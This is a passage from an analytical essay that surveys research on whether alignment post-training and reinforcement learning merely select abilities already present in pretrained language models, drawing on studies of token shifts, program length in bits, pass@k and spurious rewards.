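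How shallow the effects are also depends on the training method. Qi and colleagues extended the effects deeper into the answer by adding training examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of training, and its method suppressed harmful text about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens.

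Some of what a model has learned may not show in its output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a tuned model's internal activity still distinguishes harmful from harmless content deep into a response, even when the text shows little sign that the model is using this distinction.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) report a related effect in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained models to be safe, weakened that safety with other training, and then repeated the safety training. The models relearned safety faster than they had first learned it. The first round can speed up the second even when it has left little trace in the models' output probabilities, so a small change in outputs doesn't guarantee a small change inside the model.

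### Does needing more data mean learning something new?

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the corollary on tasks with right answers. They trained base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps. Scores kept rising, roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. Every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. (The curve has to bend eventually, since no model can get more than 100%.)

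The researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept decreasing as the number of examples grew to the full training set. On multi-step questions, training on 1,000 task examples gave 36% accuracy, compared with 21% for LIMA's 1,000 examples. The models learned the format quickly, as the hypothesis predicts, but then kept improving, which the corollary doesn't predict.

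This is good evidence against the corollary, but weaker evidence that the examples taught new abilities. The model may have improved slowly because it couldn't reason about mathematics and needed many examples to learn how. But a model that could already reason about it, though unreliably, might also need many examples.

Learning from few examples also doesn't show that the knowledge was already there. In another experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. The base model correctly answered 8% of direct questions about them, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. After training on one question and answer per event, it correctly answered 65%, so a single example was often enough to teach a new fact. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to whether the model knew something beforehand, though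 a hundred news items don't refute the hypothesis that a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining.

They also put the news item, which contained the answer, in the prompt. The base model still answered only 49% of the direct questions, while a version first trained on older multi-step questions answered 86%. An 8-billion-parameter model can surely find a singer's name in a sentence, so most of that gap seems to come from the base model failing to do what the question asked.

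The follow-up questions needed a second step, such as naming the singer's father. The base model answered 34% of them correctly and the trained version 71%. A base model trained on LIMA's examples got 48%, so general practice at answering questions accounts for a little over a third of the gap. The rest could come from a better ability to combine facts, or from more practice at combining them when asked.

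Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, separated the format of examples from their content. They gave a 1-billion-parameter base model eight short addition examples with wrong answers, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then used reinforcement learning on GSM8K, with a program checking the answers. The model then solved 69.3% of the test problems within two tries, compared with 60.7% when it started from thousands of correct worked solutions and 35.0% when it started with no examples.

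The eight examples can't have taught arithmetic, because their arithmetic was wrong. They taught the model how to lay out an answer, and this was apparently what reinforcement learning needed to get going. But the reinforcement learning drew on 7,473 problems with known answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could already solve them. (Whether reinforcement learning can create abilities is a separate debate.)

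The exact ranking is also uncertain. Eight *correct* additions led to only 60.9%, and it is hard to see why wrong sums would work better than right ones, so differences of eight points may be partly luck. Most of the other small sets of additions, right or wrong, still beat the full solutions.

All of these experiments used demonstrations or automatic checks. Raghavendra and colleagues note that they didn't test RLHF, so the power law may not hold for preference labels.

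### How much of alignment is restyling?

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the superficial part of alignment training directly. A language model processes text through many layers, and the last layer turns the result into a score for every possible next token. They froze all of base Llama 2 except this last layer, then trained it to match the predictions of Llama 2 Chat, the tuned version. The resulting model can choose different words, but its earlier layers still process text as the base model does.

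For the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Test | Base model | New last layer | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| TruthfulQA answers both true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Harmful requests that got the most harmful rating | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxicity score | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the last layer was enough to match the tuned model on safety and toxicity. Averaged over two sizes of Llama 2, it recovered 58% of the improvement on GSM8K and 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. These shares varied a lot between models. On GSM8K, the method recovered only about 25% of the improvement with Mistral 7B and 38% with a small Qwen model.

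One GSM8K problem is to find the total cost of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With the new last layer, it calculated the cost of each item correctly ($204, $160 and $330) but gave the total as $894. The tuned model did the same steps and got the right total, $694.

The restyled model reasoned better than the base model, even though only its choice of words had changed. A language model bases each new word on the ones it has already written, so writing out the steps gives it intermediate results to use. This makes style hard to separate from ability. If the new layer mainly learned layout, then writing out the steps, which is a change of format, nearly quadrupled the score in this test.

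That last condition may not hold. The final layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million parameters, and Chen and colleagues trained it on questions from the same four benchmarks, so it may have learned more than style.

The remaining gap is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues attribute it to a deeper ability to reason and use context. But even if the base model has that ability, adjusting the last layer can't bring it out when it depends on earlier layers working differently. The experiment tests what a new last layer can do, which is not quite the same as testing what the model already knew before alignment training.

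### Few tokens, large effects

In the pastry problem, the right and wrong totals differed in only one digit, and in a tally of changed tokens that digit counts only as much as a "However".

The same pattern appears on a larger scale in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Given the same text, one trained version made nearly the same predictions as the base model at more than 83% of positions, and the other did so at more than 98%. By the standard of the earlier token studies, this is a superficial change.

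The team then let the base model write solutions and replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices. As they replaced more, the base model gradually recovered the trained model's gains. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy to the base level. Changing 2% of the tokens in a 5,000-token solution changes 100 tokens, and a few of these can determine which method the model tries.

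So a small change in tokens can change behaviour a lot. Training may still be selecting among outputs the base model could already produce, because at the positions that changed, probability mostly moved between tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

Reasoning models also differ from ordinary assistants in where the changes fall. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues repeated the token comparison with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and several much smaller models. The tokens the models disagreed on were again mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", and they clustered at the beginnings of sentences. But over the course of an answer, the disagreement fell to about 20% of tokens and then rose again to around 30%, whereas in ordinary assistants it fades.

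Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions. A small reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout, so the difference in model size isn't the main explanation. However, a verbal habit that recurs in every sentence would produce the same pattern. Their conclusion depends on whether a real check follows the word "wait", and whether the base model could have done that check.

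Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by changing the internal activity of base models. They sorted sentences written by reasoning models into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector, a pattern of numbers that pushes the base model towards that step when added to its internal activity. The base model then wrote the solutions, while the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add and when.

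For models trained by reinforcement learning, steering only about 5–12% of tokens closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. The largest base model rose from 69.5% to 95.5% on GSM8K, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. Steering with random vectors gave worse results than no steering, so the improvement depended on the specific vectors used.

The method closed only 11% of the gap for models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly taught models when to use reasoning steps they already had, while imitation taught new ones. They acknowledge that the vectors may have worked badly for the imitation-trained models. The first result also depends on using the trained model to identify every point where a step is needed.

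If this is right, the distinction also matters for human feedback, because training on demonstrations is imitation too. An expert's worked answer might give a model an approach it would never have produced itself, whereas a preference between two of its own answers can only favour something it has already done. The teachers in this experiment were AI models, so extending the result to human experts is a guess.

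The hypothesis doesn't clearly account for knowing when to check a sum, which is neither a format nor a fact, or for how a model interprets what it reads. If you hear that some of the guests have left, you will probably assume that others are still there, although "some" doesn't strictly exclude "all". *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) measured how models interpret "some" when they answer without reasoning first. The base version of OLMo-3 chose the everyday reading, "some but not all", in 75.6% of cases, but in only 39.7% after training on written-out reasoning. In Tülu 3, the everyday reading fell from 46.2% to 14.1% with preference training.

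The base models could evidently read the word "some" either way, so this looks like another case of selection. But the training changed what the models took a sentence to mean, and probably no one who chose the training answers was thinking about that word.

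## How many bits does it take to adapt a pretrained model?

People who think alignment training is superficial have pointed to small datasets such as LIMA's thousand examples, to small changes in a model's parameters, and to prompts that need no training. These are hard to compare, since nobody knows how many training examples one good prompt is worth. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues convert all three into bits by asking how long a program must be to get a given score from a pretrained model.

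### The shortest program that works

In this framework, a task consists of the possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. In the running example, school mathematics, an input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and an output scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A program's score is the average score of its outputs over the inputs.

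The complexity of task T at score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

The program has to contain everything it uses. One that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, because it has to read English, plan the steps and do the sums. With access to a language model it can be much shorter. Write θ for the model's weights (its trained parameters) and C(T_δ | θ) for the length of the shortest program that can use them. The information the model holds about the task is the difference:

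$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

Suppose the shortest program that performs a task is a billion bits long without access to the model and 5,000 bits long with it. Then the model contains all but 5,000 of the bits the task requires. The difference between the two lengths is never negative, because a program can ignore the model. It also can't be much larger than the compressed weights, because a program without access to the model could include a copy of them.

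Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a particular string. Task complexity extends this idea to any number of inputs and to imperfect scores. It depends heavily on the target score, because reaching 90% may take far fewer bits than reaching 99%.

Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks are complex without the pretrained model but need only a short program with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can get at each program length. They set no cut-off for a "short" program or a "high" score because they see no principled way to choose one.

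### Prompts, examples and adapters

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, so every measured length is only an upper bound. If a 5,000-bit program gets a model to 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits. It is hard to find any good program without a pretrained model, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate only C(T_δ | θ), the information the model is missing for the task. They don't estimate how much the model already holds.

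They built three types of program. A prompt program contains a few examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task as in URIAL, and puts them before each question. A data program contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. An adapter program contains numbers, trained in advance, that modify the model's weights.

The model itself can compress the text of prompts and training examples by a method called arithmetic coding. The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible first token, with widths equal to the model's probabilities. It keeps the segment for the actual token, divides that segment in the same way for the second token, and so on to the end of the text. If the tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the last segment is 1/64 wide, and it takes about six bits to specify a number inside it. The program stores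 only that number. When it runs, it uses the same model to reconstruct the segments and recover the tokens.

Each token therefore takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues added up these bits instead of running the coder, which would have been slower. If a model can already translate, a French sentence takes few bits to encode once the program has supplied the English one.

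A data program can save more by decoding one batch of examples, training the model on it, and using the updated model to decode the next batch. Donoway and colleagues describe the same scheme in their story of Alice and Bob. Both update their copies of the model after every label, so Bob ends up with Alice's trained model although she never sends him any of its billions of parameters.

Adapters take more space. A typical weight matrix might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA, a common kind of adapter, leaves this matrix unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices. At the smallest setting, each thin matrix is a single row or column, so there are 8,192 numbers to train. A model has hundreds of weight matrices, though, and according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, the smallest LoRA for Llama 3 8B has about 3 million parameters, or 48 million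 bits at 16 bits each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried a variant that learns how many numbers each matrix needs and how precisely to store them.

The program's length includes its Python script but not the standard software libraries the script loads. Someone could cheat by hiding the whole program in a library, though the researchers note that they did not.

### What a few thousand bits can do

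The tests used three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, taken from the end of their first training stage. Before adaptation, they scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score from 22.63 to 34.43. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100.

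These programs are about 500 bytes long, the length of a short paragraph, and most of that is ordinary code. The script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits without any examples. The shortest useful programs were generally prompt programs, and if the 4,358-bit program was one of them, its prompt took 654 bits. At one or two bits per token, that is enough for a few worked problems.

A few worked problems can't teach a model arithmetic, so Olmo3 32B must already have been able to solve most of these questions. This is stronger evidence for the selection view than LIMA's result, because LIMA's thousand examples could have taught the model a good deal.

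Further gains required much longer programs. Olmo3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a single ImageNet photograph. That program is about 275 times as long as the 4,358-bit one and scored six points higher. Even the largest programs did not improve on this substantially. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that software can check, such as a word limit, the models needed somewhat more than 10 million bits to reach their best scores.

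Prompt programs scored best at the shortest lengths, data programs at intermediate lengths, and adapters only at the longest. So the three older arguments for superficiality are compatible, since each applies to a different part of the same curve.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues made far smaller adapters in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, using fixed random matrices to spread a handful of trained numbers across a whole model. A program could regenerate the matrices when it runs, so it would need to store only the trained numbers. Training 13 numbers, or 208 bits, with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%.

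That model had already had post-training, and it may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters for the same result. But the effect also appears in models without post-training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of it took thousands or tens of thousands.

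Learning from demonstrations seems to require more trainable parameters than learning from rewards. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 parameters on written solutions instead of rewards, Qwen reached only 83%. Their explanation is that a written solution contains many details irrelevant to its correctness, such as its exact wording, and the training signal doesn't separate these from the details that matter. Rewarding correct answers avoids this problem because irrelevant details average out over many attempts.

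A data program's length has the same flaw. It includes the bits for every name and number in a word problem, whether or not the model learns anything from them. Donoway and colleagues remove this part with a measure called excess description length:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{test}}$$

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode label i when it first appears in training, and L_test is the average number needed to encode a new label after training. If encoding 100 labels took 80 bits during training, and the trained model would need half a bit for each new label, then the model has learned 80 − 100 × 0.5 = 30 bits of information that helps with new cases.

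An experiment by Donoway and colleagues gives a way to check whether a low bit count indicates an existing ability. Models first learned to multiply using the usual symbols, then trained on a related task that required multiplication. Learning multiplication first cut the information needed for the second task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated their measurements on models with random weights, after pretraining, and after post-training. With random weights, the best Olmo3 7B could do on GSM8K was 1.1%, however long the program. It did reach 26.6% on IFEval, presumably because a model can satisfy some of the instructions by accident. Pretraining raised the best scores a great deal, but only long programs could reach them:

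| Pretrained model and test | Best score | Program length at that score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 7B, GSM8K | 67.6% | 5 million bits (0.6 MB) |
| Olmo3 7B, IFEval | 68.5% | 25 million bits (3.1 MB) |
| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 58.4% | 50 billion bits (6.2 GB) |

The last of these is probably a huge overestimate. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion parameters, so 50 billion bits is enough for a complete new set of weights at 16 bits each. But the GSM8K training data fits in about 30 million bits. If that data produced the new weights, a program that contained the data and redid the training would be less than a thousandth as long. No program of that kind on the curve did as well, perhaps because of the training settings the researchers tried.

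After post-training, a program's length hardly mattered beyond about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte. The best scores also rose, with SmolLM3 going from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the high scores that pretraining makes possible.

However, the post-training data for both models included the training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which the researchers acknowledge could partly explain the result. A program doesn't have to supply examples that the model has already seen. In that case, post-training has just moved the bits from the program into the weights. Post-training used about 150 gigabytes of data for SmolLM3 and 180 for Olmo3, so there were many bits to move.

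The comparison also covers more than post-training. The researchers count only the first training stage as pretraining, and SmolLM3 was trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens between that stage and post-training. Olmo3's post-training included both demonstrations and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. So the fall in program length can't be credited to human feedback in particular.

### Do short programs answer the critics?

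Raghavendra and colleagues, like Lambert, took the superficial alignment hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best score, and both found that scores keep rising with many more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. A short program can get a model most of the way to its best score, even if the last few points need far more information.

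This makes the hypothesis compatible with the steady improvement from more data, but also harder to refute. Without a fixed limit on length or a fixed score, almost any curve that rises early could count as support.

Their reply to Chen and colleagues is more convincing. The new last layer that recovered only part of the tuned model's gains on GSM8K is an inefficient way to adapt a model, since storing it takes about 2.1 billion bits for Llama 2 7B. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on Olmo3 7B, it scored much lower than much shorter programs. This suggests the shortfall came from the method rather than from missing knowledge.

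BitDelta, a method from 2024, compresses the changes made by fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3, that would be 3 billion bits, about a hundred times the size of the GSM8K training data.

### Few bits can still be hard to guess

Program length counts the bits a task needs, regardless of their source. The GSM8K examples in these experiments came from MetaMath, a collection that extends GSM8K's training problems with versions rewritten by a language model. Nobody made new judgments for the study, so its numbers don't measure how much people contributed.

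The length of the final program also doesn't measure the work of finding it, and a small update can result from a lot of feedback. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, for up to 90,000 right-or-wrong judgments. The 13 numbers learned from them can store at most 208 bits of that information.

Even if a model needs only a few thousand bits, it could not necessarily have supplied them itself. There are 2⁴³⁵⁸ possible programs of 4,358 bits, a number with 1,312 digits, so nobody could find the right one by guessing.

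This overstates the difficulty, because any programmer could write most of the code, and many different prompts would work about as well. Suppose one in a thousand of the prompts the model might write for itself would take it to 72%. Somebody who can recognise a good prompt then needs about ten bits to select one, even if it takes 654 bits to write down. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't measure this fraction, which determines how much information has to come from outside the model.

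For some tasks, the fraction is tiny even though the program is short. A prompt saying that everyone in Sam's office writes in lower case might compress to 30 bits, which means the model gave it about a one in a billion chance. Nothing in the model's training favors this sentence over countless others about how offices write. None of the 30 bits are redundant, even though they are very few compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

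A long program can also be full of redundant bits, for example if it stores a thousand practice problems that the model wrote for itself.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improves its answer to a problem by asking a stronger model up to ten yes-or-no questions, each answered with one bit. Across eight benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding, this closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on the easier tests and 7–38% on the harder ones. The small model could think of useful questions but apparently couldn't answer them reliably, so it probably couldn't have supplied these bits itself. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking up the questions, however. The bits are also specific to each problem, so a thousand problems would take up to 10,000 of them, whereas a single 4,358-bit program works for all of GSM8K.

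Task complexity also assumes that a scoring rule already exists. Scoring is easy with GSM8K because it has an answer key. Somebody who knows Sam's office would have to score a model's notes before anyone could measure how many bits the model needs to write notes that suit the office.

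## Can reinforcement learning produce abilities the base model lacked?

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and coding, where a program rather than a person checks the answers. This evidence is still relevant to human feedback, because the training step is the same whether the scores come from an answer key or a reward model. If that step can only favour answers the model already gives occasionally, training on human preferences has the same limit.

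### Counting tries

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each try,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail on its first try, but it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. So pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 roughly indicates which problems it can solve at all. If reinforcement learning only makes existing answers more common, it should raise pass@1 but not pass@256.

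In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. For coding and for problems with pictures, they started from models that had already had some post-training. The trained models did better on the first try, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries per problem. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 tries per problem.

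They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on olympiad-style problems it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Given enough tries, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, a math competition. The base model solved the same 19 and four more. In a sample of coding problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of tries tested.

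### Lucky guesses

With enough tries, a model can get the right answer without sound reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tries per problem on that test. Random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems in 1,024 tries each.

Because a model can reach a correct answer by guessing or through faulty reasoning, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest questions that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions. On AIME, after the researchers removed questions that were easy to guess, it had at least one for five of six.

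Even careful readers can miss mistakes, though. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as examples of correct reasoning, one of them for a problem about what 900 residents own. In that solution, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so the model reaches the right answer, 73. Its method was sound, so the answer wasn't exactly a guess, but getting it right took some luck.

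Lucky guesses can't explain the whole result, because the same pattern appeared on the coding problems, where passing a full set of software tests by accident is nearly impossible.

### Why training loses rare answers

In theory, training shouldn't lose any right answers, because the exact best policy under a KL penalty makes a right answer more likely, however rare it was before. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) attributes the losses seen in practice to the small number of tries used in training.

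In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight. Each answer then gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average and s is its standard deviation. (A tiny constant added to s prevents division by zero.) If all eight answers are wrong, they all equal the average, so every score is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. When the model solves a problem 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups.

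Twenty passes through the data would give 160 tries at that problem and, if the 1% success rate held steady, an 80% chance of at least one success. But the model is also training on easier problems, and those updates change the same parameters. They can make the rare correct answer even rarer before the model first produces it.

Zhou tested a fix that kept the model close to the base model on problems the base model had failed in all eight tries. Training on the other problems ran as usual. This improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO.

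Some of the drop in pass@256 also comes from training for too long. Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. So a model whose pass@256 falls might still have learned to solve some new problems, while losing the ability to solve a larger number of others.

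### Improvement without any feedback

If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model already does, it should be possible to do the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) does this by sampling answers in proportion to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the whole answer and α is greater than 1.

Choosing whole answers in proportion to their probability raised to a power α differs from choosing likely words one at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with 40% probability, and another leads to two answers with 30% each. Choosing word by word favors the second opening, which has a total probability of 60%. Choosing whole answers with α = 4 selects the first opening 61% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is more than twice 0.3⁴. There are too many possible answers to list, so the program starts with one, rewrites it from a random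 point onwards, and keeps or discards the new version depending on how probable each version is.

The method nearly matched GRPO on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and beat it on HumanEval, a test of coding, which GRPO's training did not cover. It uses no labels or checker, so the improvement came from the base model's own probabilities.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model at 13 points during reinforcement learning. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well throughout, scoring 0.80 to 0.84 for one kind of mistake on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output but not how it represents mistakes internally.

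This model provides little evidence for such a strong conclusion. Its first-try accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so there was little improvement to explain. The earliest version tested had also already been through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and the experiment can't show what happened before that. Pass@256 actually rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, but this seems to be a difference of three problems out of 128.

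### Do the rewards have to be right?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several kinds of reward, some of them deliberately useless. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
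| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

On this test, rewarding correct answers raised the score by only 7.7 points more than rewarding answers at random. Other Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the bad rewards, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the coin-flip result to clipping in GRPO, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to within a fifth of its old value. A probability of 90% can't rise by a fifth, so clipping never limits its rise but does keep it from falling below 72%. Coin flips push the probability up and down equally often, so on balance it drifts upwards, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

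One of those habits, reasoning by writing Python code, was useful. Qwen2.5-Math does this even when it can't run the code. It did so in 65% of answers before reinforcement learning and over 90% afterwards. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without.

But this can explain only about half of the gain from the coin flips. If those two accuracies had stayed fixed, a model that used code in every answer would have scored 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The actual gain was 21.4 points.

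One possible explanation is that Qwen had memorized the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that they had leaked into its training data. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. On a set of problems that had not leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, the weaker rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage.

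*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, the paper counts questions as leaked if the model answered them incorrectly before training and correctly after, which assumes part of its conclusion.

Leaked tests don't fully explain the gains from random rewards either. Mao and colleagues used made-up arithmetic problems in their coin-flip experiments and still saw large gains in some runs. They also trained two saved versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards and got different results, so the difference must lie in what each version had already learned. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that random rewards work mainly by making the model more certain of what it already tended to write, which would hurt a model with bad tendencies. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question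 open because the studies used different models, prompts and settings.

A higher score after training doesn't show that the content of the feedback caused it. Researchers can test this by repeating the training with shuffled labels and attributing only the difference in scores to the feedback's content. This applies to human preference labels as much as to answer keys. The choice of model also matters, and much of the published work on new reward methods relied on Qwen.

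### Problems the base model never solved

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create an ability comes from puzzles that the starting model couldn't solve at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming syntax for the solutions, so the pretraining text couldn't have contained those solutions.

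Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles in one family. All 12,800 attempts failed, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. After training on 742 similar puzzles, it solved essentially all of the test puzzles.

Sun and colleagues found that pass-or-fail rewards alone didn't teach a model to solve a set of programming puzzles, because it never passed. So they first gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program handled correctly. This got the model started, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. After they went back to pass-or-fail rewards, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, and then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

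The partial credit mattered because it distinguished between failures. Human comparisons can do this too, since a person can often tell which of two broken programs is closer to working. Preference labels might therefore help on problems where a pass-or-fail checker gives no signal, if the person can tell which failed attempt is closer to working.

Longer training may also help. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for thousands of steps and reported new abilities on tasks where the base model did badly, such as two-dimensional letter puzzles. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that ProRL's model stopped improving after about 3,000 steps and then got worse at mathematics. It began to improve again when they raised the number of answers per problem from 16 to 512. An answer the model gives once in a thousand tries appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 but 40% of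 groups of 512. Yue and colleagues had raised the number from 8 to only 32, which helped slightly but left the base model ahead at large k.

Yuan and colleagues found that ordinary training made some problems solvable early on that the base model had failed 256 times, though the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Those 256 failures don't prove that the base model lacked the ability, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success per try would fail all 256 times 77% of the time. Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained only on problems where all eight of the model's answers were wrong, using a method that penalizes wrong answers even when there is no right one to compare them with. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. Penalizing wrong answers apparently made the model more likely to produce right ones it hadn't yet written.

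The strongest average gains from 2026 came from training that included a teacher's worked solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. The researchers then added three rounds of teaching, each with worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, followed by more reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 finished 9.8 points above that of the starting models.

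Adding about 60 well-chosen demonstrations clearly expanded the model's abilities, which had not expanded without them. Some of the new information came from the teacher, and a human expert could presumably serve as the teacher instead.

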